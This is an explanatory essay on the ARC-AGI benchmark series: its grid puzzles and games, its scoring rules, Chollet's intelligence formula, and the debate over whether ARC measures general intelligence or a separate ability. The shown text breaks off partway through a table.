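# Does the ARC benchmark measure general intelligence or a separate ability?

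## What ARC asks for and what a separate factor would be

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. People find most of the original puzzles easy, but until early 2024 the best AI systems solved only about a third of them. Since 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has maintained the series and run yearly competitions on it. The foundation calls the series ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability.

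People now cite ARC scores in arguments about how close AI has come to human intelligence. The scores support those arguments only if ARC measures what Chollet built it to measure, and people disagree about whether it does. A high score might show intelligence that other benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) miss, one specific ability, or the same general capability that any other hard test would show.

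### A puzzle and its answer

Each task in the first two versions contains a few pairs of grids, usually between two and five. In every pair, a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule from these demonstrations and apply it to a test input whose output it has not seen. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, while a language model usually receives digits. Here is a toy puzzle of the same kind, much smaller than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

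```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Demonstration 3
0 3 0     0 0 0        2 0 0     0 0 0        0 0 8     0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0        0 0 5  →  0 0 0        0 0 0  →  0 0 8
0 0 0     0 3 0        0 0 0     2 0 5        0 0 1     0 0 1

Test input
4 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 9  →  ? ? ?
6 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The rule is that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom row or land on another cell. So the right answer has an empty top row, a 4 at the left of the middle row, and 6, 0, 9 in the bottom row.

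The first two demonstrations also fit the simpler rule of clearing the grid and copying the lowest colour in each column into the bottom row. Demonstration 3 rules that out, because the 8 stays above the 1. A solver that missed this would leave out the 4 in the test grid and get the other eight cells right, but it would score zero because ARC Prize accepts only a "pixel-perfect" output. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system submits two answers for each test input and earns 1 if either matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The final percentage is the share of test outputs that the system got right.

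The toy puzzle does assume some knowledge. The solver must recognise that a coloured cell remains the same object when it moves, and must have some notion of falling and resting. ARC's designers call such basic notions core knowledge priors. They include objects, counting and simple geometry, and people have them from birth or pick them up very early. ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI Series* that it assumes no further knowledge because it wants to test fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge, and to exclude crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and practised skill. A question in English, for example, would favour whoever had read more English.

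### How the three versions differ

Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, usually need only one transformation, and a typical rule is "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but puts more into each puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In another, shapes stack up on the left or the right depending on a cue such as the colour of their outline. A third includes a key made of small coloured rectangles with holes. The colour of each rectangle shows how to paint any shape with the same number of holes, and the symbols have this meaning only in that puzzle. People took 2.7 minutes on average to do an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with roughly 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task.

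ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, drops the demonstration pairs. It consists of 135 small turn-based games on a screen of 64 by 64 cells (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. The prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and doesn't explain what counts as winning. One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by pressing keys and watching what happens. The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

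The move to games is a bigger change than the step from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. In a grid puzzle, the solver has all the evidence from the start and the goal is clear. In the games, the player has to gather the evidence and guess the goal. A finding about what the grid puzzles measure therefore may not hold for the games, even though both are called ARC.

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. This describes the puzzles, not a typical person's score. For ARC-AGI-2, it means that at least two members of the public solved each task. Chollet and colleagues report that testers got 66% of the test outputs right across all their attempts. The ARC-AGI-3 games vary even more in difficulty. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one public game finished it, while two of fourteen finished another.

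### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A puzzle tests reasoning about something new only if the solver has not seen it before, so ARC Prize keeps part of every version secret. The sizes below come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2* and from the ARC-AGI-3 paper.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Grid pairs, mostly one rule | Grid pairs, several rules read in context | Games without instructions |
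| Score | Share of exact answers | Share of exact answers | Actions compared with people's |
| Public training tasks | 400 | 1,000 | none |
| Public evaluation tasks | 400 | 120 | 25, for demonstration only |
| Semi-private tasks | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Private tasks | 100 | 120 | 55 |

Anyone can download the public tasks, and developers may train on the training set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models that run on their makers' servers. It has to send the tasks to those servers, so it can't rule out a leak. The private tasks are for the prize competition, where entrants submit programs that run on the organisers' machines with no internet connection.

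Even a private test set leaks a little information when it is reused. Every ARC-AGI-1 competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave a slight hint about which changes to a program helped. ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private results, because a narrowing gap may mean that information about the semi-private tasks has leaked.

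The sets also differ in difficulty in some versions. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation set has generally been easier than the private one. ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets matched to within one percentage point in human accuracy, so scores on them should be comparable. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games are deliberately easier, and the foundation refuses to include scores from them on its official leaderboard. An "ARC score" could therefore mean quite different things if the version and set are not given.

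### The efficiency score of ARC-AGI-3

For the games, ARC Prize counts how many actions a system needs to finish each level and compares that with people who were also playing for the first time. The formula in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a level score of 25%. If the AI takes 100 actions, the score is 1%. Without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. Only actions in the game count, so a model's score doesn't fall however long it reasons between them.

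When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the score for a level was capped at 1 and the baseline was the second-best of ten human players, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under those rules, a lucky early choice by one good player could set a baseline that nobody else could reach, and a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still ended below 100%. ARC Prize has since relaxed both rules. The baseline is now the median player among those who finished the level (the slower of the middle two when the number is even), and a level can earn up to 1.15. The equation in the April 2026 paper also squares the cap, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and the scoring documentation both give 1.15.

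Later levels count more than earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the last for 5/15, so a system that plays four levels perfectly and never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores its games relative to human performance, so its scores can't be compared directly with the accuracy scores of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A score of 25% on the grid puzzles means that a quarter of the answers were right. On the games, a system could score 25% by finishing every level with twice as many moves as a person, or by matching people in a quarter of the games and scoring zero in the rest. The difference between a model's 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and its 1% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not an 89-point drop on a common scale.

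A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with a minimal harness that treats all companies' models alike and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

Researchers can still use correlations across versions to check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on another, because correlations don't depend on the units of either score.

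### What a separate factor would look like

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. Someone who does well with vocabulary, for example, tends to do well with number puzzles too. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reviews later research showing that the pattern holds across test batteries and populations, and that a single statistical dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

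That dimension is the general factor. It summarises how the scores vary together but doesn't explain why. Spearman suspected that the cause was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson answered in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if every test drew on many small processes and the tests overlapped in which ones they used. Researchers still disagree about the cause in people, and the same question applies to machines.

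The psychologist John Carroll surveyed factor studies and built a hierarchy of abilities from them. The general factor is at the top, and fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge and other broad abilities are below it. Fluid reasoning is thus distinct from knowledge but tied to the general factor. Showing that ARC tests fluid reasoning would therefore not show that it tests something separate from general ability. At least in people, a good test of fluid reasoning is also a fairly good test of the general factor.

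A test's loading is the strength of its relation to a factor. The square of the loading gives the share of the test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor explains. If a test loads 0.8 on the general factor, that factor explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance. A separate ability could explain part of the other 36%, but some of it is measurement error, such as lucky guesses, an unlucky draw of puzzles, or a model that answers differently when asked twice. On a set of 100 tasks, one lucky answer raises the score by one percentage point.

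To find out how much is error, one can test the same systems again on fresh puzzles of the same kind. Say this shows that 10% of the variance is noise. Then the breakdown is

100% = 64% general factor + 26% specific to the test + 10% error

and only the 26% could be a separate factor, a dimension of reliable variation that remains after the general factor has gone. Had the retest put the noise at 36%, nothing would be left. A loading well below 1 is therefore poor evidence of a separate ability until somebody has measured the error.

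A second sign of a separate factor would be a higher correlation between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 than the general factor predicts. If each loaded 0.8 on the general factor and they had nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An actual correlation of 0.85 would mean that they share something beyond general capability. This might be a talent for inferring rules from few examples, or it might be practice at reading coloured grids written out as digits, which would be reliable and specific but not very interesting. Tests of rule-finding that look nothing like ARC would help to distinguish these possibilities.

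Writers on AI often describe tests as "orthogonal", which in statistics means uncorrelated. In the breakdown above, the specific 26% is orthogonal to the general factor because it is what remains after the factor's share is removed. The test as a whole is still correlated with the general factor, with a loading of 0.8. Claiming that ARC is orthogonal to other benchmarks is therefore much stronger than claiming that it contains an orthogonal part. When writers use the word loosely, they may only mean that ARC tests something different.

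Many published tables have a column headed "ARC" that holds scores on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an unrelated test with the same initials. The research group Epoch AI, in *ARC AI2*, describes it as multiple-choice questions on grade-school science, so it is close to the kind of knowledge test Chollet wanted to avoid. Krakauer, who applies Spearman's method to AI models, also has an "ARC" column. It is almost certainly the science test, because it appears next to HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two older tests of common sense. Its high correlations with other benchmarks are therefore not evidence about Chollet's puzzles.

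There are three views of what those puzzles measure. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation hold the fluid-intelligence view, that ARC tests intelligence that other benchmarks miss because they mostly reward knowledge and practised skill. On the separate-ability view, ARC measures one real ability among several, and a model can have more or less of it than its general capability would suggest. On the single-capability view, ARC measures the same capability that all benchmarks share, with some noise of its own.

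## Chollet's case that ARC tests intelligence and other benchmarks test skill

The fluid-intelligence view rests on an argument in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers had long judged machines by how well they did particular tasks, such as chess. Chollet objects that a developer can get a high score on a known task without building anything intelligent.

### Buying skill with knowledge and data

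In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, which is true when people play. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through moves using knowledge its programmers had built in. Developing it taught researchers little about human thought, and neither the program nor the know-how behind it was useful beyond similar board games.

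Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with general abilities that would have worked on other things too. We can't infer the same about a machine that plays well, because its developer may have worked out how to play and built that into the program.

Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by working out the answer themselves and writing it into the program. T. G. Evans did this in the 1960s with a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests. Developers can also get skill from training data. Chollet imagines a program with a table that lists a good move for each of a huge number of game situations. In a new situation, it looks up the nearest one in the table and plays that move. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game while barely generalising. Chollet also gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat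 top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Testing a system on more tasks doesn't help if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare for ten known tasks much as they would for one. Chollet makes this complaint about GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests popular at the time. He concludes that a fair test needs tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen. He calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalisation. The test also has to control for knowledge and practice, so ARC assumes only core knowledge and gives every solver the same few demonstrations.

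### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains from given prior knowledge and experience. His formula for it is

```
I(scope) = average, over all tasks T in the scope, of

           ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ p(C) · GD(T,C) / [ P(T) + E(T,C) ]
                         C
```

The scope is the set of tasks on which we want to compare systems. C stands for a curriculum, meaning the series of situations and feedback that a system trains on, and the sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to the required skill. The other terms are:

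- ω(T), the value we place on solving the task
- θ(T), the level of skill that counts as solving it
- p(C), the probability that the system gets that curriculum (if it sometimes fails to learn the task, these probabilities add up to less than 1 and its score falls)
- GD(T,C), the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the training situations show
- P(T), the priors, or how much of the solution the system has at the start
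- E(T,C), the experience, or how much relevant new information it receives while training

Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and R the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. M₀ is the system before training, Mₜ is the system at step t, and Dₜ is the data it receives at that step. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when it has X to work from. Then

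```
GD = H(S | R, M₀) / H(S)
P  = [ H(S) − H(S | M₀) ] / H(S)
E  = Σ [ H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, Dₜ) ] / H(S)
     t
```

GD is therefore the share of the solution that someone would still have to write after getting both the starting system and R. (Chollet's prose describes GD as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) In the puzzle with falling cells, for example, the first two demonstrations also fit a simpler rule that gets the test grid wrong. A solver with only those two demonstrations would have to go beyond that rule, so GD would be above zero.

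Two hypothetical systems, A and B, learn the same card game and both reach a skill of 0.9. The game has a value of 1, and both systems are certain to learn it. The shortest program that plays the game well is 100 bits long. Each system starts with knowledge that supplies 20 of those bits, so P = 0.2. The practice hands supply another 40 bits and leave 40 for the system to work out, so GD = 0.4.

System A absorbs the practice hands in one pass, which makes its experience 0.4. System B learns nothing from its first three passes and everything from the fourth. Because the same 40 bits are new to B every time, its experience is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The formula gives

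A: 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6

B: 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.6) = 0.2

A comes out three times as intelligent as B, although they play equally well. A third system with the whole playing program already written into it has nothing left to work out, so its GD and its intelligence are both 0, even though it also plays at 0.9. A leaderboard that recorded only skill would rank all three systems equally.

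Nobody can run this calculation on a real system because, as Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence*, no program can compute these shortest lengths, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. The lengths also depend on the programming language. In his example, the same task has a GD of 1/100 in one language and 1,000,001/1,000,100, nearly the maximum of 1, in another where every program needs an extra million bits. Gurevich doesn't think this invalidates Chollet's approach, because he sees the mathematics as its inspiration, not its foundation. He also reports that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

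### Which terms ARC controls

An ARC score is therefore not a value of I. It is a measure of skill, taken under conditions that are meant to make skill hard to buy. For the grid puzzles, the terms of the formula fare like this:

| Term | What ARC does about it |
|---|---|
| Skill | Measures it, as the share of exact answers |
| Experience with the task | Fixes it at a few demonstrations, the same for every solver |
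| Priors | Lists what the puzzles assume, but doesn't measure what a solver brings |
| Generalisation difficulty | Leaves it to the designers' judgement, with no number |
| Scope | Limits it to coloured-grid puzzles |
| Value of each task | Treats all tasks as equal |

The biggest weakness in this argument concerns priors. In Chollet's formula, everything a language model learned before it saw a puzzle counts as a prior, and he wrote in 2019 that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test". Read strictly, this would disqualify every large language model, since their priors all go far beyond core knowledge.

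The formula itself is more lenient, because it counts only knowledge that helps with the task. Knowing French history would lower a model's measured intelligence on a grid puzzle by almost nothing, while having practised thousands of similar puzzles could lower it a lot. To apply the formula, we would need to know how much ARC-like material a model has trained on, and companies seldom publish that. When o3 got its high score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set but gave no further details. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) adds that the foundation had not yet tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much of the score came from it. The rules allow training on the public set, but under Chollet's definition some of the resulting skill still comes from practice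 rather than intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3 gets closer to the formula by counting a player's actions, which roughly measures how much experience the player needs. However, an action that reveals a lot counts the same as one that reveals nothing.

### The 2019 claim and its caveats

Chollet thought that a machine with human-level performance on ARC would be very general. People could program it by showing it a handful of examples, and it could do a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like fluid intelligence. His first reason was that people's scores on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict how well they do at mental work of all kinds. His second was that a solver built on the same core knowledge as people should be able to learn roughly the same range of tasks.

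He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might prove entirely wrong, as Newell's hopes for chess had. He was especially worried that ARC might contain shortcuts that let an unintelligent program solve it. He also listed five weaknesses:

- ARC has no measure of how much generalisation each task requires.
- "Test validity is not established."
- With only 1,000 tasks, many of them may overlap in the ideas they use.
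- Scoring each task as right or wrong is too coarse, and the format is too closed.
- Psychologists have not settled what people's innate knowledge is, so ARC may not capture it correctly.

Chollet used "validity" to mean how well ARC scores predict performance on things other than tests. He wanted to measure this with large studies of people, then with studies of AI systems once some of them could solve ARC. He required this evidence in his guidelines for an ideal intelligence benchmark. He gave a reason to expect that ARC measures intelligence, but acknowledged that nobody had checked whether it does.

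To address the closed format, Chollet suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and get feedback on its answers, then scoring it by how much feedback it needed. To uncover shortcuts, he planned public competitions, because he expected entrants to quickly find any that existed.

### How the claim changed

In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique could make real headway on ARC. He was still sceptical about language models in 2024, when he discussed them on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to one listener's notes, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, he called the models "interpolative databases" that do well on benchmarks because memorisation is enough to solve them. He accepted that such models might automate many jobs, but said general intelligence "is not task-specific skill scaled up to many skills", because there is no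 end to the skills someone might need.

Patel suggested that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned something new, since it could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet replied that a model that could really generalise like that would also do well on ARC, because the puzzles are much simpler than Kalamang. His reply assumes that ARC measures general intelligence, which is the point in dispute. If it does, a poor ARC score is a good reason to doubt that the translation shows real generalisation. But if ARC measures one ability among several, a model could be good at languages and bad at grid puzzles.

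When asked what would change his mind, Chollet said he would want to see models adapt on the fly to something that wasn't in their training data. Six months later, in ARC Prize's announcement of o3's result, he called it "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He wrote that earlier GPT models fetch stored mini-programs and apply them, and speculated that o3 combines them into new ones by searching through possible chains of reasoning.

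The same announcement said that passing ARC doesn't amount to achieving AGI and that o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. In January 2025 Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows a system has some fluid intelligence but says little about how much. This is a much weaker claim than his 2019 one, that a system that solved ARC at human level would be able to do a wide range of human tasks.

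On its general page about the series, ARC Prize now calls ARC "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence", which it defines as matching the learning efficiency of humans. In its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize makes the more modest claim that the goal is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It defines AGI there as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

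Measuring intelligence and measuring the gap are different goals. If ARC measures intelligence, a model that scores twice as high should in some sense be more intelligent. If it measures the gap, a low score shows that a gap exists, and a perfect score shows only that this particular gap has closed.

In October 2026, after the Astra result, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted Chollet's complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He made it on the 2024 podcast, before o3, so he wasn't judging the latest models.

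### New puzzles of a familiar kind

Chollet's argument depends on the tasks being new, but a task can be new in different ways. He criticised CoinRun, a benchmark that tests game-playing AI on levels it hasn't seen before. Developers have the program that generates the levels, so they can train an AI on as many as they like. Chollet called the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task local generalisation. To show broad generalisation, an AI trained on Dota 2, for example, would have to learn a different game, such as League of Legends.

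ARC's puzzles are arguably more like new games than new levels, since people made most of them by hand and the rules differ from one to the next. But every puzzle in the first two versions uses coloured grids and draws on the same published list of basic notions, which makes the puzzles more like levels of one game. Chollet hoped that developers would find it hard to generate more puzzles like these, but they managed to do it.

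Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, uses the prize competitions as evidence. The ARChitects, who came first in 2024 with 53.5%, trained a language model on large numbers of artificial puzzles and then trained it further on variations of each test puzzle. They also cut its vocabulary until it could represent little except ARC grids. The 2025 winners, NVARC, scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a modified version of the same system, trained on more and better artificial puzzles. Hackett notes that in both years the prize ranked entries by skill alone, although they had to run on limited hardware. NVARC won by using more training data, which by Chollet's definition probably made its system less intelligent than the ARChitects'.

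Hackett thinks this problem has no solution. To prevent developers from preparing for the test, the organisers would have to keep even the type of task secret, but developers can't build a system for a test they know nothing about. The organisers therefore have to publish the format, and developers can then guess what the test will contain.

This view seems right that preparation is a problem, but too pessimistic about how big a problem it is. The prize winners prepared with artificial puzzles and scored 53.5% and 24%, well short of the 85% they needed for the grand prize. Knowing the format plainly helped a lot, but it wasn't enough. ARC-AGI-3 also removes much of what made preparation easy, since each game has its own mechanics and an unstated goal. Hackett dismisses the games as the same logic in a new form, because developers can still train systems towards a goal that the examiner has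 set. That objection would rule out nearly any test, even a new job, where a boss sets the goals.

Chollet's own argument about chess raises a harder problem for him. He says we can infer general ability from a person's chess skill but not from a machine's. Yet he supports his claim that an ARC solver would be widely useful by pointing out that intelligence tests predict success *in people*. To apply this evidence to machines, he has to argue that novel tasks rule out shortcuts, so a machine would need the same general abilities as a person to solve them. It might, but it might also solve them with an ability that works on small, clean rule-finding problems and not much else, and no amount of novelty within ARC would reveal this.

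Chollet's 2019 paper sorts generalisation into three kinds. It matches local generalisation to particular skills, broad generalisation to broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, and extreme generalisation to the general factor. Chollet uses "general intelligence" for the extreme kind, but he says that ARC aims at the broad kind. By his own scheme, then, ARC tests a broad ability, and concluding that it measures general intelligence requires evidence from outside ARC.

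ARC Prize replies that it keeps the content narrow deliberately, to separate a solver's ability to generalise from what the solver has already learned. That is a good reason to keep knowledge out of the test, but it doesn't show that someone who generalises well from coloured grids will also generalise well in a courtroom or a laboratory.

### Whether revisions refine the measure

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice, each time with a version harder for the AI systems of the day. Case and Danger already discuss an ARC-AGI-4, on open-ended innovation, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. A critic could fairly ask what result would count against the claim that AI lacks general intelligence, since whenever a system solves one version, ARC Prize can say that the real difficulty was elsewhere and release another.

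The way the foundation chooses tasks adds to the suspicion. It designs them to be "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so a low AI score on a new version is partly a result of the selection. You could probably find tasks that are easy for left-handed people and hard for right-handed ones, but they wouldn't prove that right-handed people lack intelligence. Tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI would be more convincing evidence if there were a great many of them and people kept finding them wherever they looked.

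Chollet's test for the arrival of AGI takes this into account. In the o3 announcement he wrote that we will know AGI is here when making tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". This makes his claim falsifiable in principle. In practice, one good set of such tasks is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived, but nobody can say how many failed attempts to make one would show that it has. The decision would also rest with the people whose organisation exists to make such tasks.

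His explanations of success are harder to test than his stopping rule. On the podcast, Patel mentioned Jack Cole, whose language-model system held the record on ARC's hidden test set at 34%. Chollet answered that Cole's system wasn't an ordinary language model, because Cole had trained it on millions of artificial ARC tasks and let it keep learning during the test. When o3 succeeded, Chollet said it was searching for programs and that simply scaling up the old models would never have worked. Both descriptions may be correct. But if every language model that solves ARC is then described as more than a language model, no result could disprove the claim that language models can't solve it.

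Chollet has a partial defence here, because he had connected ARC with program search before o3. The 2019 paper described ARC as a problem for program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits the examples, and on the podcast he said that progress would come from combining deep learning with program search. However, he had to guess that o3 worked that way.

The history of ARC's revisions also suggests that Chollet was not just moving the goalposts. Two of the main changes address faults he had described in 2019, before any system was close to solving ARC. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the closed question-and-answer format with interaction, and it scores how efficiently a player learns. Chollet also published a prediction that could have failed. In December 2024 he wrote that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and he later reported a score of 3%. The prediction was not very risky,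 since he already had early test data.

ARC Prize responds to the charge of moving goalposts by arguing that a benchmark of the remaining gap has to change. "As frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them", it writes, and each generation is meant to extend the previous one. The foundation can also point out that Chollet said all along that passing ARC wouldn't prove AGI. This defends the aim of measuring the "residual gap", but it is a much weaker defence of the claim that ARC is the only benchmark of progress towards general intelligence. A test that changes whenever AI catches up can't show on its own how far AI has come.

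Chollet's 2019 prediction is easier to test than his stopping rule. He expected that a system that could solve ARC at human level would also be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. In 2024, he said o3 was arguably approaching human level on the original puzzles. If systems that solve ARC learn new tasks outside it no better than we would expect from their scores on other benchmarks, his prediction was wrong, whatever the next version of ARC contains.

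## The case that ARC measures one ability, separate from the rest

In Chollet's own scheme, ARC tests a broad ability, one level below general intelligence. People who hold the separate-ability view agree that ARC measures something real, but they treat it as only one ability alongside others such as memory, knowledge and mathematics. If they are right, a model could be good at ARC and poor at most other things, or the reverse, and neither result would show how intelligent it is overall.

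### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Someone who calls ARC "orthogonal" to other benchmarks could mean any of these claims:

- ARC scores don't correlate with other scores.
- Progress on ARC takes different work from progress elsewhere.
- ARC has little bearing on useful work.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose all companies train their models by the same method but vary the amounts of puzzle practice and general training independently. If puzzle practice helps only with ARC and general training helps only with the other tests, ARC scores won't correlate with scores on the other tests. Yet the same method produces the progress on both, and the ability to find rules could still be useful at work.

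Suppose that doing well on ARC requires separate methods, which every company develops alongside its ordinary training. Four successive models might score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% on a knowledge test and 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% on ARC. The two sets of scores would correlate at 0.99 because both efforts progressed every year, even though neither helped the other.

As an example for the third claim, all scores might rise together because of the same training, while the jobs people want done depend on something no benchmark tests, such as keeping a project on track for weeks. ARC and every other benchmark would then have little bearing on useful work.

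### Who makes which claim

Mike Knoop came close to the first claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He had expected the best models to be near the maximum score on ARC, as they already were on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but he found very little progress in four years. He called ARC "different from every other eval that exists", because the others measure AI skill more narrowly. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* similarly suggests that if a model can do well on MMLU and terribly on ARC, the usual benchmarks may not measure progress towards AGI.

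Knoop was right about the trend, but a flat trend is weak evidence that two tests measure different things. When a test is too hard for nearly every model, almost all the scores are near the bottom and vary too little to correlate much with other tests. If only ten-year-olds took an advanced calculus exam, for example, their scores would look unrelated to their arithmetic ability.

Chollet made the second claim in the same conversation, saying that ARC was "very hard for existing AI techniques", which had reached a plateau, and that solving it would take new ideas. Patel replied that two friends of his had reported scoring 25% on the public puzzles with Claude 3 Opus, an ordinary language model. They had given the model worked examples with the reasoning spelled out and had it write code to produce the answers.

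Later results only partly support the second claim, that ARC needs separate work. The prize winners did a lot of work that was specific to ARC. But o3 belongs to a line of reasoning models that has also improved in other areas. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) credits these models with dramatic gains in logic and mathematics. Companies train them by rewarding good answers and let them try out several lines of thought before answering. So the big commercial models' progress on ARC and in mathematics seems to have come at least partly from the same work. That counts against the second claim, though it would fit Chollet's hope that ARC would prompt ideas that help elsewhere.

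The third claim came up in a forum argument about forecasting in April 2025. The post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited ARC as evidence that AGI is a long way off, since models were failing puzzles that nearly anyone can solve. One reply said it was hard to change a forecast because of ARC unless you were very confident that puzzles about abstract shapes matter for much more concrete problems, or you cared much more about some notion of intelligence than about automating intellectual work. Others objected that the designers had picked puzzles that models fail.

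The post's author conceded that ARC-AGI-2 is "more or less a puzzle game", but thought that models' failures on it were connected with AI's absence from productivity statistics. One critic agreed that language models failed the puzzles and had less economic impact than one might expect, but attributed the latter mainly to the length of task they could handle. If the two problems had the same cause, models should have become much more useful at work once they could solve ARC-AGI-2, whereas solving it should have made little difference if task length was the main obstacle.

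Another post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), advised readers to watch the ARC leaderboards as the best measure of progress towards AGI that its author knew. One argument for ARC in the April discussion was that ordinary benchmarks are like the rating of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which rose quickly although nobody took it for a measure of general intelligence.

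The comparison can be used equally well against ARC. Both camps think that ARC stands apart from other benchmarks, but that doesn't show whether ARC or the other benchmarks are narrow. To decide that, we need an account of which abilities exist and where ARC fits among them.

### ARC on a map of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as a well-educated adult's. They take the abilities this requires from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which combines Carroll's hierarchy with work by the psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Horn. The theory groups several narrow abilities under each broad one, such as induction under fluid reasoning.

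Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities and give each 10% of the total. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. On-the-spot reasoning is their name for fluid reasoning, and they divide it into five parts:

| Part | Weight | GPT-5's score | Main test |
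|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2% | 2% | Logic questions |
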